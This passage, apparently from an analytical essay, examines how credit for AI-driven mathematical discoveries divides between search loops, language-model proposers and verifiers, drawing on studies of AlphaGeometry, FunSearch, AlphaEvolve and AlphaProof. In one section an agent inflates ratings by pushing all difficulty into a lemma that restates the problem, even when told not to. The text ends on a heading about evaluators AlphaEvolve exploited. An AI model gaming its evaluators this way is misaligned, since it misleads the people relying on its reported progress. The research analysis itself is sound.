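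The result fits that view but doesn't isolate the loop's effect, because the model changed too. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 about three months after. The newer models may have done better despite the simpler loop rather than because of it. Neither study ran the controlled experiment, which would test Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal loop, or Claude Opus 4.8 in the Nexus loop, on the same conjectures.

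The budget is a less likely explanation for the gap. In Adamczewski's runs, spending ten times as much raised the share of resolved conjectures by roughly ten percentage points. If the same were true of Nexus, it would have needed over 100 times as much money per conjecture to resolve 30% instead of 9%.

The two counts also differ slightly in what they include. People reviewed the formal statements of the 44 conjectures that Nexus proved, but Adamczewski did not repeat that review for the newly resolved ones. At least one of these was true almost by definition because of how an AI system had translated it into Lean. Such translation errors seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference, since Nexus worked from the same statements.

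Adamczewski ran one controlled comparison of scaffolds, testing three models on a random sample of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Each model worked in both the minimal loop and a more complex one called DeepAgent, which can delegate tasks to other agents, keep a permanent memory and maintain a to-do list. Neither these extra features nor access to 476,000 mathematical papers made a clear difference. With 100 conjectures, the standard error of a score near 40% is about five points, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. DeepAgent also does not evolve a population of proofs, so this result is not evidence against evolutionary search.

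### Experiments in which elaborate search helped

Some controlled experiments favour an elaborate loop. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested an open evolutionary system with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. They compared the full system with a basic evolutionary loop and with a version that kept sending the model the original prompt and starting program. They ran each version three times per problem.

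Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles. For 26 circles, the basic evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many candidates to match the full system. Assumpção and colleagues also removed individual features. The system no longer beat AlphaEvolve on 32 circles when they stopped good programs from moving between its separate populations, or when they let programs move freely between all the populations. It did best when programs could move only between neighbouring populations. This suggests that details of the loop can decide whether a run sets a record.

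However, the researchers counted candidates rather than tokens, and the full system's prompts contain several earlier programs, so the repeated-prompt version probably received less computation. With only three runs, chance could also have greatly affected the results, especially on a harder problem about autocorrelation, where the full system's scores ranged from 88% to 94% of AlphaEvolve's.

Larger gains have come from systems that continue to train the model while it works on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes one called TTT-Discover. In one experiment, the task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and each version of the system generated the same number of samples:

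| Method | Running time of the best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 5,352 |
| Training, but with every attempt starting afresh | 5,329 |
| Best program written by a person | 1,371 |
| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |

The full system's program was more than four times as fast as the best independent sample, a gap far too large to close easily by correcting the number of samples sixfold. Training barely helped when the system could not build on earlier programs, although that version also used a simpler training objective. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that TTT-Discover was not compared with independent sampling using equal computation. The objection is fair, because the number of samples was equal but training also uses computation.

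Later work suggests that the benefit comes from learning during the search, and that this learning doesn't have to change the model's weights. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested a system that improves a memory and leaves the model unchanged. The system scored higher than both test-time training and ordinary search across five tasks. With a small model, it also used about 83% to 85% less computation than training did.

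Training the model during the search makes credit harder to divide, because it changes the model that makes the proposals. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that search with such training consistently beat search with a fixed model on four problems. When used without further training, a trained model made faster progress than the original on the same problem, and some of the improvement carried over to other problems. Part of what the loop had found was now in the model, so a removal test on the final system would credit the model with something the original did not have.

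### When an elaborate loop is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps explain why the experiments disagree. Suppose a solution needs m separate improvements, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of finding any particular one in an attempt. Independent sampling has to produce all m in a single answer, which takes 10^m attempts on average. A loop that keeps each improvement it finds needs only 10m attempts on average, but assume that each of those attempts costs six times as much.

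| Improvements needed | Average cost of independent sampling | Average cost of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 240 |

The loop does worse when the solution is one or two steps away, but does better by a widening margin as the number of steps grows beyond that. The calculation assumes that the verifier can detect each improvement separately. If it can only accept or reject a finished solution, the loop has no basis for choosing which partial solutions to keep, which is why agents C and D needed a model to rate partial proofs.

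Oved and colleagues found a similar division when they compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling at equal token cost. They used GPT-5-mini for most of the comparisons and repeated each task with a second model. The ranges cover the three systems.

| Task | Gain from evolution with GPT-5-mini | Gain with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
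| Packing circles | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Planning data transfers | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good program for this problem can keep improving through many edits. On the other tasks, GPT-5-mini could write an almost equally good program from scratch at a fraction of the cost. But evolution greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on data transfers, so the value of a loop depends on the model as well as the task.

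These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The researchers had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so they stopped each comparison when those ran out and used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern in programs that manage mobile networks. Prompting alone gained little after the first few answers, while evolution kept improving up to the limit of 64 proposals. This comparison did not adjust for the cost of a proposal.

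A small percentage gain can also decide whether a search makes a discovery. AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles improved on the previous record for the sum of the radii by less than 0.1%. If sampling without the loop stopped 4% short of AlphaEvolve's 2.636, it would reach only about 2.53, which is below the previous record. A 4% gain therefore matters to a mathematician trying to beat a record, even though an engineer who wants a good schedule might reasonably ignore it.

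When some memory does help, it may not need to be elaborate. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) changed repeated sampling in one way, by having the model always edit the best program found so far. With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, this method packed 26 circles slightly better than any earlier published method, after 14 rounds of 512 attempts. It clearly beat repeated sampling on this problem, but the methods did not differ significantly on a problem about sums and differences of sets. The researchers also tried adding ways to preserve variety and combine solutions, and found none of them necessary.

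But more exploration sometimes helps. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 loops on 12 pairings of a model with a mathematical problem, using over 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline loop was much like Beck and colleagues' method. Occasionally returning to a weaker program helped with some pairings and hurt with others. Methods that explore a tree of earlier programs did especially well on the Heilbronn problem. No loop was reliably best. Versions of OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler designs.

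Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the loop separately for each problem and model. They found that early progress predicted the final result well, so they started several loops at once, stopped the weak ones and gave their remaining budget to the others. This worked better than committing to one loop picked at random.

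## Replacing the language model with a weaker proposer or none

The reverse experiment keeps the search loop and the verifier but changes the proposer. Substituting a smaller model shows whether the result needed a strong model, while substituting handwritten rules or random choices shows whether it needed a language model at all. The answers differed for FunSearch, which did nearly as well with a different language model but much worse with random changes.

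### AlphaGeometry with and without its model

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. One is a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction and algebra. The other is a language model that suggests auxiliary points, which the problem does not mention but which make a proof possible.

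The engine first derives every statement it can from the assumptions. If the theorem is not among them, the model suggests a new point and the engine tries again. Suppose the theorem is that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching pairs of sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine makes all the deductions, so a bad suggestion wastes time but should not lead to a wrong proof.

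The researchers tested this system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and also tried other sources of auxiliary points with the same engine:

| Source of auxiliary points | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Handwritten heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's model, with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry's model | 25 |

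The model therefore helped solve 11 more problems than no suggestions did, and seven more than the heuristics did. Its lead did not come from more attempts, because the heuristics ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation, and the model still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget.

GPT-4's suggestions let the engine solve only one more problem, so general knowledge of language and mathematics helped little here in 2024. The researchers trained AlphaGeometry's specialist model from scratch on 100 million proofs that the engine had generated from random figures. About 9 million of these proofs used auxiliary points. Some of the credit for the model's suggestions therefore belongs to the engine.

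### Similar scores without a language model

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, April 2024) revisits an algebraic method that Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. The method turns the assumptions and the theorem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points, then checks whether the theorem's equation follows from the others. To make D the midpoint of BC, for example, it uses 2x_D = x_B + x_C and the same equation for the y-coordinates. It needs no auxiliary points. In principle it can decide all 30 problems, but in practice it often runs out of memory.

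Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each, even though they could not translate four of the 30 into their software. They then ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. This combination solved 21, between the averages for bronze medallists (19.3) and silver medallists (22.9). The engine alone had solved 14, so Wu's method added seven, compared with the 11 that the language model had added. The full AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those seven, so the engine, the language model and Wu's method together solved 27.

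Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept the cycle of suggestion and deduction but chose the points without a neural network. Random points solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28. It uses coordinates to find and favour points in special positions, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle already in the figure. The researchers count AlphaGeometry's score as 24 because they found that one of its published proofs assumed, without proof, that three points lie on a line.

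Duan and colleagues also rebuilt the engine, so their test does not isolate the effect of replacing the language model. Their engine solved 15 problems alone and took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's, so it could test many more suggestions in the same time. AlphaGeometry's model might also have scored higher with the faster engine, but they did not report results for that combination or for random points with the old engine.

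They also compared the methods on 409 olympiad problems, which people had rated for difficulty. Random choice and HAGeo had 2,048 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

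To fit the time limit on their hardware, the researchers had AlphaGeometry keep only 16 candidate constructions at each step, compared with 512 in the original experiments. This probably lowered its scores somewhat. AlphaGeometry did not pull ahead of random choice on the harder problems, though one might have expected a trained model to do so even with fewer candidates.

These follow-ups show that olympiad geometry at this level did not require a language model. They do not show that the model contributed little to the original system, since nothing else Trinh and colleagues tried with their engine came close to solving 25 problems. But the model's seven-problem lead over handwritten rules depended on the quality of those rules and the speed of the engine, and both later improved. In HAGeo, most of the credit that would have gone to the model goes to the people who designed the heuristics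 and rewrote the engine.

Google DeepMind also improved its own system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes the first version as limited by the scope of its geometry language, the speed of its engine and the capacity of its model. The new version improved all three and solved all 30 problems, so the final score alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the better model.

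### Why random choice works in geometry

Geometry is unusual because there are few possible moves. Take a figure with ten points, no three of them on a line. It has 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point in another, 360 feet of perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others, and 630 intersections of two lines. That makes 1,125 candidates for an auxiliary point. If a program makes 4,096 attempts and adds six random candidates each time, its chance of including the right ones in at least one attempt is:

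| Particular points the proof needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% |
| 2 | about 9% |
| 3 | about 0.03% |

This count is only a rough guide, because a later point can depend on an earlier one and a theorem may have several proofs. But it helps explain why random choice solves most of the easy problems and very few of the hard ones.

The engine can also usually derive everything that follows from a figure within seconds, so a suggestion only needs to supply the missing point, without any reasoning. A program can also draw the figure with exact coordinates and look for coincidences that haven't been proved yet, as HAGeo does. Few other areas of mathematics have both such a small set of moves and such a capable engine.

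### FunSearch with random changes

FunSearch, the 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve, provides evidence from a much larger space of moves. Its record cap set of 512 points came from only 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, a team would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of finding it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore compared proposers on an easier task. An admissible set is a collection of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones, and the aim was to find a full-size set of 3,003 vectors. Each proposer had five runs in the same loop:

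| Proposer | Runs that found the full set | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Codey, Google's code-writing model | 2 of 5 | |
| StarCoder, an open model | 0 of 5 | Sets large enough to improve on the previous best bound for cap sets |
| Random changes to the program | 0 of 5 | At least 240 vectors short |

The difference between the two models may be due to chance. If they were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would be Codey's 22% of the time. The failure of random changes is much more convincing, because those runs stopped improving despite generating more than 50 million programs, about 20 times as many as the language models wrote.

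The random proposer, which inserted, deleted or altered simple operations such as addition and square roots, also had considerable human help. The researchers tuned it so that it could reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already discovered, and repeatedly had to add operations it lacked. It failed even with this help, which is strong evidence that the language model mattered.

Random changes still came within about 8% of the full size, better than the researchers had expected. They attribute this to the rest of the system. FunSearch with Codey also failed in all five runs when the researchers removed the program skeleton that people had written, or when they stopped it from building on earlier programs. The model, the skeleton and the search loop were therefore all necessary for the full-size set.

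Conventional software also did worse than FunSearch on this problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of a standard constraint solver for at least 50 hours each. Even with extra constraints that an expert had worked out by hand, the largest full-size set it found had 330 vectors. FunSearch found one with 792, and later one with 3,003 after the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets.

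FunSearch's prompts did not tell the model what problem it was helping to solve (Davis, 2024). Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree that the model probably made little use of context, and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The model's advantage over random changes therefore probably came from familiarity with how people write code rather than from insight into cap sets.

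The blog post *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms, makes a similar comparison with genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs through random changes. Many of these programs don't work, whereas a language model usually writes complete and valid ones. According to the post, the model's knowledge of the problem is an even bigger advantage in AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can describe the task in detail.

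A language model can help even when random changes always produce something valid. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that searches for formulas to fit data. In one experiment, its developers replaced the language model with a standard genetic programming operation that swaps a random part of a formula for another random part. This always produces another formula, but the language model's formulas were more accurate on average over five runs on two datasets.

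### The ablations in the AlphaEvolve paper

Novikov and colleagues tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication, and two of them on kissing numbers:

| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model received the same starting program every time | Both problems |
| No context | The prompt left out explicit background on the problem | Both problems |
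| No evolved prompts | The system no longer improved its own prompts | Matrix multiplication |
| No whole-file editing | The model could change only the loss function, which measures the error | Matrix multiplication |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of small and large models | Matrix multiplication |

Every reduced version did worse than the full system, and Novikov and colleagues conclude that each component brings a significant improvement. They present the results only as curves, averaged over three runs and over all the matrix sizes or dimensions tested. The curves therefore don't show whether a reduced version could still have found the 48-multiplication method, which was a result for a single matrix size.

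Only the last version in the table replaced the proposer, and it removed both the stronger model and the variety that comes from using more than one model. Replacing the large model with a second small one would have been a fairer test of model strength. The paper reports no version without a language model, so these ablations cannot show how AlphaEvolve would compare with random changes or a conventional search.

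Conventional search has since reduced the number of multiplications for several matrix sizes. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports a method that moves between multiplication schemes by small algebraic steps, without a language model. Some of its searches started from schemes that AlphaEvolve had found, so AlphaEvolve's models deserve some credit for the resulting improvements.

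### Stronger and weaker models in the same loop

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of proposers. It compares 15 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in one fixed evolutionary loop. The eight tasks included planning short routes, fitting equations to data and writing rules for packing items into bins. Every model started from the same candidates and made ten proposals in each of 30 rounds. Each model ran twice on each task, for 72,000 proposals in all.

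The study also measured each model's performance without evolution, as the best of 12 direct answers. Models with better direct answers usually finished higher after evolution, but some with nearly equal direct scores had very different final scores. On routes through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started at a similar level, but Gemini kept finding improvements while Mistral kept producing novel routes that were no better. Across all the runs, the frequency of improvements explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the direct answers did, and the novelty of the proposals explained almost none.

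Comparing those two predictors is a little unfair, because a run that improves often tends to finish well almost by definition. But Zhang and colleagues also mixed models within a run to change how often it made small refinements, and the final scores changed as they had predicted. Their results suggest that general model rankings are an imperfect guide to which model will work best in a loop. A smaller model can beat a stronger one if it is better at refining earlier candidates.

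On circle packing, the choice among recent models made little difference to the best result. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), the open system OpenEvolve reached best scores of 2.541 with GPT-5, 2.541 with GLM-5.2 and 2.542 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same budget. GPT-5 had the lowest average of the three, 2.418, but with only three runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.123, the difference may be due to chance. A second system, GEPA, reached a best score of 2.541 with each of the three.

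*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) helps explain why such different models reach the same score. In the paper's runs with 26 circles, the model wrote two kinds of program. Those that placed the circles in fixed rows never got beyond about 89% of AlphaEvolve's score, while those that passed a rough arrangement to a standard numerical optimizer from the software library SciPy reached nearly 100%. In one run, the first program to use the optimizer came in the 13th generation and raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84. In another, the model kept writing fixed arrangements for 437 generations.

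The decisive idea was therefore to use an optimizer, which any engineer could have put in the starting program. Once a model proposes using one, the optimizer produces most of the remaining improvement, so a stronger model can add little. People can also skip the language model and write the problem directly for a general-purpose solver. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), prompted by AlphaEvolve's results, does this for circle and hexagon packing and reports improved solutions.

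### When the model matters most

Suppose a random change improves the current candidate with probability r, and a model's proposal does so with probability m. Replacing the model with random changes multiplies the average number of attempts needed to find an improvement by m/r. If m is 1 in 10 and r is 1 in 1,000, the loop needs 100 times as many attempts. That may still be worthwhile, since random changes take almost no compute to generate. If r is one in a trillion, the loop would need more attempts than anyone could realistically run.

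The ratio grows quickly when several changes must be made together before the verifier can detect any improvement. A factor of 100 for one change becomes 10,000 for two and a million for three. Editing a program usually requires several changes at once, since a new routine may need a dozen correct lines before it runs. A formal proof does too, since Lean rejects it if any step is wrong.

The language model therefore matters most where random edits almost never yield a valid improvement. It matters least where there are few possible moves and a strong engine does the remaining work, as is largely true of olympiad geometry. FunSearch is closer to the first case, even though its skeleton confined the changes to one short function. The model should matter even more in AlphaEvolve, which edits whole programs, but without a test of random changes this is an inference from how the system works.

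Whether a task needs a strong model depends instead on how far m falls when a weaker model takes over. On circle packing, m may fall only a little, since three different models reached almost the same best score, probably because each could eventually write the call to an optimizer. It seems to fall a long way on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, since neither of the smaller models solved any of them in the simplest agent. So credit for a good packing may belong to language models in general, while credit for those proofs belongs more to the particular model that wrote them.

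## Working out what the verifier contributed

The experiments with weaker proposers all left the verifier in place. Taking it away would show little, because the search could no longer choose among its candidates. It is more useful to ask when a system uses its verifier, since the same checker can do three different jobs:

- Filtering: the verifier accepts or rejects finished answers, as the hidden tests did for o1-ioi's programs.
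- Guiding: the verifier scores imperfect or unfinished candidates during the search, and the search loop builds on the better ones, as in circle packing.
- Teaching: the verifier's verdicts decide which attempts the model trains on, so they change the model itself.

### Why guiding can matter more than filtering

Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model proposes the correct step once in 100 tries at each one. The system needs about 10^10 full attempts on average if its verifier can only check finished answers, but only about 500 single-step tries if the verifier can check each step.

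The verifier supplies about 33 bits of information whether it acts as a filter or a guide. A filter supplies them all at the end, while a guide supplies 6.6 bits after each step, early enough to avoid the work that would have followed a mistake. Counting bits would therefore miss most of the value of guidance.

The figure of 500 assumes that the verifier can recognize partial progress, and many verifiers can't. Lean can confirm that a step is legal, meaning that it follows the rules of logic, but many legal steps lead nowhere. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed steps are legal and only one of those 10 is correct:

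| What the verifier can recognize | Steps the model must propose, on average |
|---|---|
| Only a finished solution | 50 billion |
| Whether each step is legal | 5 million |
| Whether each step is correct | 500 |

Checking legality saves a factor of 10,000, but recognizing real progress would save another 10,000. Something other than Lean has to judge progress, and it can be wrong. In AlphaProof Nexus, a language model rated the unfinished proofs. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated proofs from failed runs, they found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Such a proof looks nearly complete but makes no progress, and the agent still produced them when told not to.

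Numerical scores can mislead in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to place 17 points in the plane, with no three on a line, so that no six of them form a convex hexagon. The score was the number of convex hexagons, and AlphaEvolve got it down to one. Mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points contain a convex hexagon, so reaching zero was impossible, even though a score of one looks very close to success.

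### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof uses Lean for all three jobs. A Lean user builds a proof from tactics, short commands that each carry out a step, and after every tactic Lean shows what is left to prove. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compare this to a single-player game. Their method follows AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

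AlphaProof is built around a fairly small language model with 3 billion parameters. The model reads what is left to prove, suggests six tactics at a time, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search runs the suggestions in Lean, discards any that fail, and explores the rest as branches. If the estimate for a branch is T more tactics, the search values the branch at 0.99^(T − 1), so an estimate of five tactics gives 0.96 and an estimate of 50 gives 0.61. A bonus for promising tactics that the search has rarely tried keeps it from following one branch too long. When a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them.

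In AlphaProof, Lean checks whether each step is legal, and the model estimates progress towards a proof. The model learned to make these estimates from proofs that Lean had accepted, so how it guides the search also depends on Lean's checks during training.

Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict code and mathematical text, using about 300 billion tokens.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a public library of Lean proofs written by people.
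3. It practised on Lean statements by reinforcement learning. It tried to prove or disprove each one, and trained on the attempts that Lean accepted.

The third stage needed far more Lean problems than people had written. The researchers trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. It produced about 80 million Lean statements from roughly 1 million problems by translating each one in multiple ways. Wrong translations were still useful, because AlphaProof could practise on a statement whether or not it matched the original problem.

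The translation that prepared the exercises took about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The reinforcement learning on those exercises took about 80,000.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the system ends up with hundreds of thousands of them. A copy of the model then trains on the variants and the target together until it proves the target or runs out of budget. The variants help because Lean can't measure partial progress. The model can't learn from the target until the target is proved, but it can prove easier variants much sooner and learn from those proofs.

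### What each part of AlphaProof added

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. Experts had written the olympiad problems in Lean.

| Method | Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
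| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The system reached most of its final score after two minutes of search, which is strong evidence that the earlier training was valuable. Test-time training added about 15 points on the olympiad problems compared with the longer search, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computation. The longer search had gained 10.5 points over the two-minute search with 360 times as much computation, or about four points for each tenfold increase. If that rate had continued, 500 TPU-days of plain search would have solved about 56% of the olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, not far below the results with test-time training.

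This is a long extrapolation, and search may well stop improving much earlier. Hubert and colleagues say test-time training often solves problems that more search could not. But the table doesn't compare the two methods on equal budgets, so it can't show how much of the 15 points came from learning and how much from the extra computation.

The amount of computation also matters for credit. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main stage of reinforcement learning. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that AlphaProof alone could solve none of their nine Erdős problems, but they used only its tree search, so their result doesn't show what test-time training could have done.

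The results also varied by subject. The translator's figures below come from a separate test on 50 olympiad problems, and the solve rates come from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues.

| Subject | Translator correct on first try | AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 38.6% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 11.2% | 20.3% |

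AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, the subject that the translator handled worst, possibly because it could learn from Lean only on problems the translator had managed to express. Combinatorics may also just be hard for both systems, since its problems often describe games or arrangements that are awkward to write in Lean.

### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof became famous through the olympiad of July 2024, where it and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of the four problems they solved earned the full seven points:

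| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2 to 3 days |

AlphaGeometry 2 earned 7 of the 28 points, and AlphaProof earned the other 21. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, not counting the time needed to put the problem into formal language (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

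Experts translated the other five problems into Lean by hand, and their first attempts at problem 5 failed after more than a day. The automatic translator could probably have replaced the experts on the three problems that AlphaProof solved (1, 2 and 6), because it translated all three correctly in a side experiment. AlphaProof's official proofs, however, started from the experts' versions.

Problems 1, 2 and 6 asked for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean can't check a proof until someone has stated what it should prove. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. Gemini deserves credit for proposing the answers,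 and AlphaProof and Lean deserve credit for most of the selection on problems 1 and 2.

### Credit when the checker has trained the model

As with other systems that keep training their model, a removal test would credit AlphaProof's model with what it had learned from Lean's feedback. Training replaced much of the search. The final model solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, and Hubert and colleagues say earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more. Someone who saw only the final model might conclude that it hardly needed a checker.

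Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same amount of search, gives a better estimate. Hubert and colleagues did this and found that the solve rate rose throughout training. But Lean, the translated problems and the model's own attempts produced this gain together. Isolating Lean's share would require training a second copy of the model on the same problems with a less reliable verifier.

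However, about 90% of the training examples in this stage were steps that the model had proposed itself, and the rest came from people's proofs in Mathlib. Lean was used to select which of the model's attempts to train on, so it filtered the training data instead of the final answers.

It seems fair to credit a skill to the model once training has finished, as people do with a student who had a good teacher, while naming the verifier as a source of that skill. Test-time training complicates this. The researchers stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 problems came out, but the copy that proved problem 6 was produced afterwards, by days of training on variants of that problem. The proof is evidence of what the whole system could do with that extra training, and only indirectly of what the original model could do.

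### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, but most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a fraction p of the model's attempts are correct. The verifier accepts all of these, but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

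| Share of attempts that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct, if f = 5% | Accepted answers that are correct, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% |

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found problems on which 1% or fewer of a model's samples were correct. On open research problems the share can be far smaller, so a verifier good enough for routine programming can be useless for discovery.

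Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs worked. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

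Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted points for wrong programs that passed the tests. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but the formula applies to any model. They exempt proof checkers from the limit because proof checkers don't accept wrong proofs.

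Later work studies how to use a faulty verifier well. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the model's coverage and the verifier's error rates together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measures the verifier's errors, then divides a budget between new attempts and repeated checks, allowing for the chance that a verifier makes the same mistake twice. If 1% of attempts are correct and f is 5%, a second, independent check raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%, but a second check that repeats every mistake of the first leaves the share at 17%.

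Verifiers also reject correct answers. This does less harm to the search, which can continue, but it can lead people to give the model too little credit. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents revive old software. The test's developers found 28 defects in their verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One program failed only because an output had the wrong name, and it passed every check once someone changed that name. Adamczewski reports that Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its collection of open problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not reliably recognize a correct solution.

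### Evaluators that AlphaEvolve exploited

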